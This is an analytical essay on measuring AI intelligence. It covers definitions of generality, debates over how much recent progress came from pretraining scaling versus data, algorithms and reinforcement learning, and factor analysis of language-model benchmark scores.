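Chollet thinks critics of AI are being consistent when they stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, though AI researchers sometimes complain that this moves the goalposts. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with a general ability that would have worked on other things. Skill at chess is therefore good evidence of intelligence in a person. But a program may have reached the same skill by another route, in which case its skill mostly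 reflects the intelligence of its programmers.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. The definition covers a stated range of tasks and takes account of what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. For a system that reaches the required skill on one task, the core of his formula is

$$\frac{GD}{P + E}$$

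P is priors, the share of a solution that the system contained before training. E is experience, the amount of new and relevant information it received during training. GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the training examples did not supply. The full measure also multiplies by the level of skill and the value of the task, and averages over tasks and possible courses of training.

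Suppose two systems learn the same game to the same standard, so an ordinary benchmark would give them the same mark. If the generalisation difficulty is 0.6 and both have priors of 0.1, but one needed 0.2 units of experience and the other 0.9, the first scores 2 and the second 0.6.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A program learns from two examples, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"), and must then label −0.1. The correct label is "true". The simplest rule that fits the examples labels only positive numbers "true", so it gets −0.1 wrong. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. A system that keeps only the shortest summary of its past may therefore discard information it needs for new cases.

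Like Υ, the measure can't be calculated exactly, because P, E and GD all depend on the lengths of shortest programs. Estimating them for a commercial model would also require detailed knowledge of its training data. The measure may also leave out part of what people mean by intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. For example, an elderly judge who struggles with new software may still decide hard cases better than any of their colleagues.

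Defenders of breadth have two better replies. First, a buyer often wants only the skill, and Chollet agrees that performance is the right measure when the task is the whole goal. Second, it gets harder to produce skill from stored answers as the list of tasks grows. A lookup table for Dota 2 is conceivable, but one for law, chemistry, programming and poetry would need examples of nearly everything people write about. Success across all of them is therefore some evidence that the system has learned more than stored answers. That evidence is weaker the more closely the tests resemble the system's training text, and a language model's training text covers an enormous amount.

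### Time and brute force

A system can also succeed by using more computation when it answers. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Amazon researchers Achille and Soatto (2025) study tasks where a program can check any proposed answer, as a proof checker does for mathematics. In principle, such tasks require no learning, because a machine could try every possible answer until one passed. They conclude that graphs of accuracy against model size can mislead because they ignore time. With unlimited computing power, a model could be what they call a savant, reaching perfect accuracy without understanding anything.

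They start from an older theorem about a universal solver, a program that can solve any checkable problem:

$$T_U \le 2^{\ell}\, T_A$$

T_A is the time the best program for a task would take, T_U is the time the universal solver takes, and ℓ is the length of the best program in bits. If that program is 100 bits long, the universal solver may take 10³⁰ times as long. Learning reduces this delay, in their account by a factor of at most 2 to the power of the number of bits that the training data shares with the solution. With 80 shared bits, the factor of 10³⁰ could fall to about a million. They propose judging intelligence by success per unit of time or computation.

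No existing model works by pure brute force, since even a one-page proof has far too many possible versions to try. But the Epoch Capabilities Index takes each model's best result, so two models with equal scores may have done very different amounts of work.

Success per hour can favor a system that gives up on hard problems. Suppose one system solves 100 problems, 50 easy and 50 hard, in ten hours each. Another solves the easy ones in an hour each and gives up on each hard one after an hour. The second has five times as many successes per hour, even though it solves none of the hard problems. Achille and Soatto accept that the right balance of time and accuracy depends on the user, which makes their measure hard to use for a single ranking. They also restrict their theory to tasks with a known checker, which leaves out most everyday work.

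### Are people general?

Most measures of breadth, including the ten domains and Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, use people as the standard. In February 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, argued that this standard depends on the illusion that people are general. People look general because the tasks used to judge generality are ones that people can do or learn to do. Evolution made us good at moving about and recognising objects, which are hard for computers, and left us poor at much that is easy for computers. Goldfeder and colleagues think we overlook our limits because we rarely attempt the things we can't do.

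LeCun had already argued in public that human intelligence is not general. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Universal intelligence is what Υ measures. Hassabis meant that a brain, like an idealised computer, could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

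Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people aren't general in either sense, because real brains have limited time, memory and attention. One kind of rule turns 30 yes-or-no facts into a single yes or no. There are about a billion combinations of facts, and almost every possible rule of this kind is so irregular that the shortest way to state it is to list the answer for every combination. Nobody could learn such a rule or would want to, and any other learner would also need the whole list. Every real system fails a standard that requires learning every possible rule, so failing it doesn't show that people are especially narrow.

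Chollet has better examples, because they involve simple tasks. People can quickly find a route through a small number of cities on a map that is close to the shortest. But when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the trivial rule of always going next to the farthest city. People are also very good at fitting flat shapes together, much worse with solid ones, and effectively helpless in four dimensions. These results show that human ability is uneven even on well-defined problems.

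Chollet concludes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but in ordinary speech "general" can have limits. A general practitioner, for example, treats only humans. The more useful disagreement is about what to measure. Chollet wants to test AI on tasks that matter to people, because those are the only tasks we can assess meaningfully at present. Goldfeder and colleagues worry that a human standard sets the target too low and leaves out useful tasks that people can't do.

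They therefore want to replace AGI with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would qualify if it could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks beyond human ability. They would measure how fast a system learns instead of testing thousands of finished skills, because they think that testing would never end.

Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal keeps more of breadth than they suggest. Its scope, "any task people can do", is as broad as that of most definitions of AGI, except that the system must be able to learn the tasks rather than already do them. Somebody still has to decide which tasks to use when measuring the speed of learning, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave it to others to define "useful". Speed also partly reflects what a system already knows. A model that has read thousands of pages of Spanish will pick up Catalan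 faster than one that has read only Finnish, even if the first model is the worse learner. Chollet's formula would correct for this head start, which a measure of speed alone does not do.

They also dismiss Υ as infeasible because no finite system could do well in every environment. That would be a good objection to Υ as a goal, but a measure can be useful even if nothing ever gets the maximum score.

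### Accumulated skills and understanding

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, distinguish capability from intelligence. A calculator is very capable, but it can't notice that two of its functions are alike or adapt one of them to a new purpose. A gifted mathematician is often bad at arithmetic but can explain many things with a few ideas. Their favourite example is the inverse-square law, under which an effect falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Physicists have used it for gravity, electric charge and sound. Krakauer et al. call this doing "more with less", and think that language models so far have mostly done "more with more".

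If they are right, higher scores on more tests are the wrong evidence, because a large enough collection of separate tricks would produce them too. One small experiment shows how hard it is to detect such tricks from outside. Researchers trained a model only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had apparently formed an internal picture of the board, a compact idea that would account for many different moves. A later study argued that the model had learned many separate rules of thumb. Both accounts explain the same correct moves, so only evidence from inside the network could decide between them.

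Krakauer and colleagues also stress that people can learn from very little. In one experiment, monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols by trial and error, and developed a similar pattern of activity in part of the brain. People who had the rule explained to them developed that pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has shown this in a language model. A sceptic could point out that language models routinely follow new rules given in a prompt. Krakauer and colleagues would presumably want evidence that the instruction had reorganised something inside the model, as it did in the human brain.

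In *AGI versus “broad, shallow intelligence”*, Marcus describes language models as able to attempt almost anything but too unreliable to trust. "Shallow" here means that they use the right words without grasping the ideas behind them. The essay dates from the time of OpenAI's o3, so its examples, such as botched answers to river-crossing puzzles, are a poor guide to current models. Marcus also notes that particular mistakes come and go, perhaps because developers react to the ones people share online, and this observation is less dated. If developers repair mistakes one at a time, scores can rise without any gain in understanding.

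In *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Daniel Kilov (2026) replies that people mostly do "more with more" too. In a well-known experiment, people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is likewise to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one version, only 3 of 15 people found it without a hint.

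Experts often transfer their skill poorly to other tasks. Kilov cites studies in which radiologists were no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a picture book, and neurologists did badly with heart cases. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, stronger players had more trouble adapting than weaker ones. Kilov concludes that experts look flexible because they have usually met so many situations that hardly any are new to them. If we call that intelligence in people, we should also call an "archipelago of experts", a system of millions of narrow modules with no unifying ideas, intelligent, and a count of skills would then be a reasonable measure of intelligence.

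Kilov suggests that some scientists who keep finding deep connections are just lucky. He writes that if 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, about ten will get 15 or more heads. The correct figure is about 200, which strengthens his argument.

The evidence counts against the idea that people readily spot deep similarities, but it is weaker support for the archipelago view. When the experimenters told people to use the story about the general, 76 per cent found at least part of the solution in one experiment, and everyone solved the problem in another. People needed only a few words of prompting, as Krakauer and colleagues would predict. A neurologist who is bad at cardiology can also retrain as a cardiologist. A system with an archipelago of skills would match this only if it could learn new ones by itself, and a list of its present skills would not show whether it could.

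### AGI as a goal for research

Some critics argue that breadth also does harm when it becomes the goal of a whole field. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that talk of AGI makes six traps worse. Among other effects, the paper says, such talk gives a false impression that researchers agree on what they are trying to build, and encourages vague experiments that no result could refute. It also hides political and ethical choices behind technical language, lets luck and money decide which goals researchers adopt, and tends to exclude other disciplines and communities from the decision.

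The remaining trap, "generality debt", bears most directly on breadth. It resembles technical debt, the extra work programmers face later when they take a shortcut now. A developer who calls a product general can put off deciding what it is for, who will use it and what counts as failure. Someone has to answer those questions eventually, perhaps a hospital that has already bought the product. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from the variety of tasks to whether a result surprises people, and note that most papers leave the intended meaning unspecified.

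They recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue several at once and involve more people in choosing them. Raji and colleagues similarly recommend testing systems with benchmarks for concrete tasks in a known setting, and studying the systems' errors to learn about what the benchmarks don't cover.

Some of the damage is hard to demonstrate. Researchers were chasing benchmark scores long before AGI became a common aim. Precise definitions of AGI also exist now, including Hendrycks's ten domains, whatever their faults. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues with calling for an open examination of disagreements about AGI. If researchers do need a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is even vaguer than AGI.

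Benchmarks have also had mixed effects on research. In the 1960s chess drew so much attention that researchers neglected other problems and methods. ImageNet had arbitrary categories and too many photographs from a few rich countries, yet Raji and colleagues accept that the current deep-learning movement would not have been possible without it. A poorly justified target can apparently still produce useful research, especially if it is hard and everyone can measure progress towards it. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that AGI is a bad goal but want to replace it with another single goal, although they also argue that research suffers when everyone follows the same approach.

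### Whether depth and adaptability do better

Measuring depth instead avoids some of these problems. A chess rating needs no weights for different tasks, does not depend on whether human intelligence is general, and sets a very specific goal. But the weighting problem returns in any domain with more than one objective. Anyone designing a test of medical skill has to decide how much a rare cancer counts against a common infection. Chollet's objection also applies most strongly to depth, because it is easiest to produce skill through training data or built-in knowledge when the skill is confined to a single domain. A measure of depth can therefore be an excellent guide to how well a system does a job and still reveal very little about its intelligence.

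Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, use "depth" in a different sense. They say that real intelligence must create new categories, reconcile them by giving reasons, and keep a consistent identity over time, and that breadth grows out of this kind of depth. But these conditions are no more neutral than a list of tasks, since Marcus would ask first for reliability, and Krakauer and colleagues for economy.

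A measure of adaptability directly answers Chollet's objection, at least if it corrects for what the system already knew. But the tasks still have to be weighted, and the weights determine whether a system that learns languages quickly and card games slowly scores above or below one that does the reverse. Chollet's own formula includes a value for each task, which he calls subjective. Leike and Hutter's trap also applies to a measure of adaptability, because Υ already rewards agents for learning the rules as they go.

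Developers can also optimise for a test of adaptability. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are sceptical even of ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of puzzles for measuring how well a system handles new problems, because publicity has turned it into another contest for the top score. Keeping the questions secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles.

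## How much recent progress came from scaling pretraining

Defenders of scaling cite the progress of the past four years as evidence, and critics reply that much of it came from elsewhere. Several things changed in those years. Models got bigger and trained on more text, which developers also chose more carefully. Better algorithms achieved more with the same compute. Post-training grew from a minor final step into a large part of the work, and models began to reason at length before answering. In the strict sense, scaling pretraining means only making models bigger and training them on more text.

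The leading companies rarely disclose either number, so outsiders mostly have to work from release dates and test scores. Even with full disclosure, it would be hard to say how much each cause contributed, because the causes interact. Reinforcement learning, for example, needs some successful attempts to start from. If a pretrained model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts will include a success only about 6 per cent of the time. If a better pretrained model solves it once in 20, the figure is 96 per cent. Suppose that better pretraining alone would raise a model's score by 10 points, reinforcement learning alone by 5, and both together by 30. Pretraining gets credit for 10 points if we add it first and 25 if we add it last, and there is no reason to prefer either order.

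The changes also came at about the same time. Epoch AI found an acceleration in AI capabilities around the arrival of reasoning models. Within a few months, companies had begun to spend more compute on each answer, use more reinforcement learning and have models write out their reasoning. One of Epoch AI's four metrics showed no acceleration. It was an index based on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on work under such tight limits. If so, reinforcement learning may have caused the acceleration in the other metrics, but a single metric is thin evidence for this.

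### OpenAI's loss figures

Developers can measure a model's loss before post-training begins, so they can use it to look at pretraining separately. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its pretrained models, starting with GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code, which it keeps out of the training text. In an article about GPT-4.5, Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, explained the reason for using held-out text. A model that has read much of the internet has often seen public test questions, or close variants of them, so a higher score may only reflect memorization.

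GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models have gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

These small differences multiply over a long text. GPT-3.5 gave the right token a probability of 37 per cent (the geometric mean over all tokens), GPT-4 gave it 40, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47. At 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's range, the probability would be 50 per cent. For a typical passage of 100 tokens, the model at 0.76 gives the actual text about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

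Cotra and Denain, with a colleague at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, plotted the 13 losses against release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the earlier rate and eleven months at the later one. The ratio is uncertain, partly because the later line covers only nine months. METR now puts it between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

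Loss also fell less evenly than the earlier line suggests. Three years at 0.022 a year add up to less than the 0.08 difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After GPT-4, loss hardly changed, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model with a clearly lower loss. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

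Part of this plateau was deliberate. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, writes that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, not smarter. A company that reaches last year's loss with a much smaller model has improved its pretraining, but the improvement lowers the price instead of the loss. The chart of loss against training compute that Raschka has asked for would show this improvement.

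### Why loss fell faster in 2026

Toby Ord, who considers the returns to scaling poor, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible, since OpenAI admits its test sample is small. A change in vocabulary may also distort the curve. GPT-4o's vocabulary is about twice as large as GPT-4's, and a larger vocabulary tends to divide text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.90 per token on a 300-token file, for a total of 270. If the new vocabulary divides the same file into 270 tokens, an equally good model will have an average loss of 1.00. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, GPT-4o was a better predictor than its loss suggests, and part of the plateau after GPT-4 is an illusion. But GPT-4o came out in 2024, so its new vocabulary can't explain a sudden fall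 two years later.

Ord also objected that newer models train with more focus on code. A company that doubled the share of code in its training text would probably get a lower loss on code even if its model became no better at anything else. Ivanov's comparison of code with web pages eases this concern, but outsiders can't repeat it on OpenAI's models.

Another explanation is that OpenAI released several years of delayed work at once. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that public information already explains most of the jump. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, and outside estimates suggest that the very largest training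 runs take three to four months. So OpenAI may have fixed its training problems, applied the improvements it had saved up, and then quickly scaled up a few times with computing power it already had. gw considers this the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

AI tools may also have begun to speed up research on pretraining itself. Pachocki thinks another burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, and Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to it.

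OpenAI's next few models should help decide between the last two explanations. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76, which OpenAI described in November 2026, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year. If the jump was mostly a backlog, later models should return to roughly that rate, and getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than a year and a half. At the rate METR measured for 2026, the same drop would take five to six months.

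Anthropic also released a loss curve, on 4 December 2026, with a commentary by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 study of scaling laws at OpenAI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Each company tests on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

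This fits the idea of a backlog quite well, since a company that never stalled would have less catching up to do. But if Anthropic's loss really did start falling faster too, a backlog at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation. Better chips or help from AI tools would have affected both companies.

### The same loss, different scores

Kaplan's main reservation about loss is that large-scale reinforcement learning barely changed it while making models much more capable. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the commentary, gives figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from AECI, an index similar to Epoch AI's.

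| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The losses of GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002, but o3 scores 22 points higher. The best models have gained roughly 13 to 16 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so if the two scales are similar, OpenAI got about a year and a half of progress from almost identical pretraining. GPT-4.5, by contrast, had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. At that rate, gaining 22 points through pretraining alone would have required a loss of about 0.84, which OpenAI's models reached only in 2026. This calculation is rough because GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o also differed in their post-training.

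Reinforcement learning taught o3 to work through a problem at length before answering, so its gain came from both that training and the extra compute it used on each answer. The table doesn't show how much of the 22-point gain came from each. According to OpenAI's post, written reasoning does not lower a model's loss. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same effect. oaoage reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

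These comparisons don't show that pretraining is unimportant, because they hold the quality of the pretrained model roughly fixed and vary what came afterwards. If o3's reinforcement learning had started from a pretrained model as weak as GPT-3.5, the model might have solved too few problems to learn much from its successes.

The timing of progress at each company also points to reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that was still growing in 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) compared companies' progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Frontier progress roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, but the acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed none. Anthropic's progress then doubled in speed in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests this happened because large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reached Anthropic about a year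 after OpenAI, and not, as many people thought, because coding agents were helping Anthropic's researchers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, so this explanation depends on the amount of reinforcement learning, not on reasoning as such. It is plausible but hardly proven, since it rests on two companies and noisy scores.

Ivanov made a more systematic estimate using 19 open-weight models with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. By this estimate, progress at constant loss is 52 per cent as fast as progress overall, and falling loss accounts for the rest, about 6.4 index points a year. The estimate changed most when the analysis used models from only one company, but 52 per cent stayed within the margin of error in every check.

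The estimate probably understates how much post-training has contributed since 2023. Every model in the sample was already a reasoning model, so the estimate leaves out the gain from introducing reasoning. For OpenAI, the step from GPT-4o to o1 added 15.5 points at the same loss. Ivanov acknowledges that open-weight models may also differ from the leading closed ones. Developers of open-weight models can train them on answers from stronger models, which could raise their scores without much change in loss.

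Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits to loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Ivanov calculates that such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress if the 52 per cent figure applies to closed models. Kaplan warns that developers might respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. They could also change the measured loss by training or testing a model differently, as oaoage explains.

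### Why capability indices show no break in 2026

METR finds no break in trend in 2026 in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own index, although one would expect OpenAI's models' test scores to rise faster if its pretraining improved so much faster that year. On 5 December, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a note that, according to Techkoll, had received less review than METR's full reports.

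They suggest that models differ in how much better they do when they can write more before answering. A model that uses extra tokens well can score higher on benchmarks even if its loss has hardly changed. Both indices give models a lot of freedom in how many tokens they use. OpenAI's models have relied on pretraining and long output in different proportions over the years.

Suppose that in 2025 better use of output added 14 index points and better pretraining added 2, and that in 2026 better use of output added 6 and better pretraining added 10. The index would rise by 16 points each year, but the loss curve would bend sharply downwards in 2026.

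The weakness of this explanation is that it requires gains from longer output to slow down just as gains from pretraining speed up. That would be a coincidence unless OpenAI moved its best researchers and its chips from work on longer output to pretraining. The missing break might also mean that loss on OpenAI's code exaggerates how much the models improved in general, which would revive Ord's doubts about the curve.

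### Better text or better models

Loss can fall because of a larger model, more text, better text or a better algorithm, so scale doesn't explain all of the fall either. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (September 2026), Patel and Han tried to separate the effect of the text from the effect of everything else about the model.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe reflecting the techniques publicly known at the time, and a public collection of training text. The 2019 recipe was OpenAI's GPT-2, and the text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the recipe was OLMo-2, an open model, and the text came from scrapes of the whole internet, filtered with a program that predicts which pages will make a model better.

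Patel and Han then combined designs and training text from different years, for example by training the 2019 design on the 2025 text, and repeated this with different amounts of compute. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because loss on any test text would favour models trained on similar text.

At the largest budget tested, the newer training text cut the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. That is about 3.6 doublings of efficiency from text and 1.9 from design, so text accounts for roughly two-thirds of the total. The two improvements were mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. A developer can therefore benefit from the newest design without the newest text.

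But their largest budget was only 10¹⁹ operations, about a sixty-thousandth of what DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. Patel and Han think both numbers could mislead if applied to leading models. A small model has little capacity, so bad text harms it a lot. A large one may do better if it is trained on nearly all the text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run has to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality. The problem is severe for leading companies, which train on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times what the Chinchilla balance recommends. So the factor of 12 is probably too high for them.

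It is also uncertain how long text can remain the main source of improvement. Filtering a fixed collection of text can't improve models forever, and Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can add to the collection, though they see no particular reason why it couldn't. They also cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that much of this work is trying different texts to see which produces the better model, and that AI systems might soon do this by themselves.

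The factor of 3.7 for design is probably too low. Patel and Han argue that model research mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, and less because it saved compute. As training runs grow, the signals that adjust the parameters can grow out of control or shrink to almost nothing, the chips can run out of memory, and data can move between them too slowly. Much research has gone into solving these problems, but experiments with small models capture almost none of the benefit because small models rarely have them.

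### Algorithms whose benefit grows with scale

Some of these methods help large models a great deal but don't help small ones. The standard design for language models compares each token with every other token in the passage, so a passage of 1,000 tokens needs a million comparisons and one of 100,000 tokens needs ten billion. Sparse attention, one of the innovations Patel and Han mention, compares each token with only some of the others. If it compares each token with at most 1,000 others, it doesn't reduce the comparisons for the short passage, but it cuts those for the long one a hundredfold, to 100 million.

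A method can also improve the rate at which loss falls as compute grows. Suppose that the reducible loss falls as compute to the power 0.10 under an old method and to the power 0.11 under a new one, and that the two perform equally well at a budget of C₀. The old method then needs more compute than the new one to reach the same loss, by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{0.1}$$

where C is the budget of the new method. If C₀ is 10¹⁹ operations, the largest budget in Patel and Han's experiment, the factor is 1 and the new method looks worthless. At 10²³ operations it is worth 2.5 times the compute, and at 10²⁶ five times. The exponents are invented, but they show why there may be no single answer to how much algorithms have improved.

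Hoffmann's Chinchilla rule corrected Kaplan's rule for how large a model to train with a given amount of compute. The two rules give the same model size at some budget, so a laboratory that compared them there would have found no difference. With 10,000 times as much compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model about eight times larger than Hoffmann's.

Other methods get less useful as compute grows. Careful filtering of text may be one of them, as expert knowledge was in early chess programs. A laboratory that judges ideas only by small experiments will tend to pick such methods and reject some that would have worked better at larger scale. It can reduce this risk by testing at several sizes and checking whether the benefit grows or shrinks. But the final test is a very large training run, which only a few companies can afford.

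### Size and data alone

Scaling, in the sense of repeating the same recipe with more parameters and more text, explains only part of recent progress, and it seems to explain rather little of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Falling loss accounts for about half of the total progress in open-weight models, but some of that contribution came from better text and better algorithms. Enlarging GPT-4 alone would not have produced most of o3's improvement over it.

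Size may still have been a major factor. Training a model of 2026 size with 2019 methods would probably fail, and using 2026 methods with 2019 compute would produce a far weaker model, so one could credit either the methods or the compute with everything a 2026 model can do. When methods help only at scale, the two contributions can't be added up, because neither achieves much without the other.

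Defenders of scaling sometimes avoid this problem by counting any use of more compute as scaling, including reinforcement learning and long answers. Most recent progress then counts in their favour. But the Chinchilla formula predicts only the loss of a pretrained model, so it can't show that spending more on reinforcement learning will bring equally regular returns. Critics have a similar difficulty, because they often argue that the field should pay for better text, algorithms and post-training instead of size, and the companies that build the largest models already spend heavily on all three.

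OpenAI could settle part of the question by publishing the training compute and loss of each of its 13 models. If the recent models lie on the same curve as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more compute lowered the loss. If they lie well below it, better text and methods account for most of the improvement.

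## Whether performance across many tasks reflects one ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index describes each model with one number, which works well if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at the rest. Otherwise, two models with the same score may have different strengths. Psychologists have argued about the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. He proposed that a single quantity, *g* or general intelligence, explained this pattern.

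### How factor analysis works

Here are the scores of four imaginary models, in per cent:

| Model | Law | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 48 | 22 | 33 |
| Q | 52 | 38 | 51 |
| R | 62 | 48 | 49 |
| S | 78 | 52 | 67 |

Law and maths scores have a correlation of 0.87, and coding scores have a correlation of 0.90 with each of them. To find out how much of the variation between models a single number can capture, a researcher first puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its spread. The researcher then computes the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the three scores that keeps as much of that variation as possible. In the example, the weights are almost equal, and the sum accounts for 92 per cent of the variation. The other 8 per cent includes differences such as Q beating R at coding despite being worse at law and maths.

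If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

Five unrelated tests would give 20 per cent, and five tests with correlations of 0.71 would give 77.

Factor analysis is closely related to this method but also allows for error. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) writes its basic equation as x = Lf + e. Here x is the list of a language model's scores and f is its hidden abilities. L holds the loadings, which set how strongly each test depends on each ability, and e is whatever affects only one test, such as wrong answers in the marking key. Researchers must also decide how many factors to keep. A strict method, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it is larger than nearly all the factors found in random data of the same size.

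Neither method shows why scores are correlated. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that a general factor can appear without any general ability. If a mind has 100 small, unrelated skills and each test draws on a random 80 of them, two tests will share about 64 skills, and their scores will have a correlation of about 0.8 (64/80). The first component of five such tests would account for about 84 per cent of the variation in scores. Another theory, mutualism, is that separate abilities help one another to develop, as learning to read helps a child to learn history. A strong general factor is therefore a good reason to summarise scores with one number, but it is weak evidence that one ability produced them.

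### The rise and fall of G

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied principal component analysis to language models' benchmark scores and examined how the result changed over time. (David Krakauer also co-wrote the paper that contrasts doing "more with less" and "more with more".) The data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Most scores came from the companies' own reports, and 58 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs had no score.

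Only 19 models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. Among these 19, the first component, which Krakauer calls G, accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. In people the usual figure is 40 to 60 per cent.

Some of that 90 per cent arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer therefore calculated how far each model scored above or below the level expected for its release date, and repeated the analysis on these differences. All ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and G's share fell to 77 per cent.

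Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using the four benchmarks with the most data:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In Krakauer's reading, G peaked while every company took the same approach, training larger models on more text, and declined as they began to specialise with reasoning models, extra training on code, and designs that use only part of the network for each token. Krakauer concludes that language models have general intelligence in the psychologists' statistical sense, but are becoming more varied beneath it, like a "society of minds". The paper recommends studying the many dimensions of intelligence instead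 of pursuing AGI. It also objects to testing models without the tools they now use, such as web search, and compares this to forbidding a literate person to write during a test.

The evidence for a decline is weak. In Krakauer's checks, random data for seven models on four benchmarks reached a share of 64 per cent about one time in twenty, and with only four models this would happen more often. The last row of the table is therefore little evidence either way, and Krakauer treats it only as a description. The fall from 92 to 80 per cent is based on 15 models. Average scores also rose considerably between those two periods, and as models approach the maximum score on a test, chance differences make up more of the variation and weaken the correlations.

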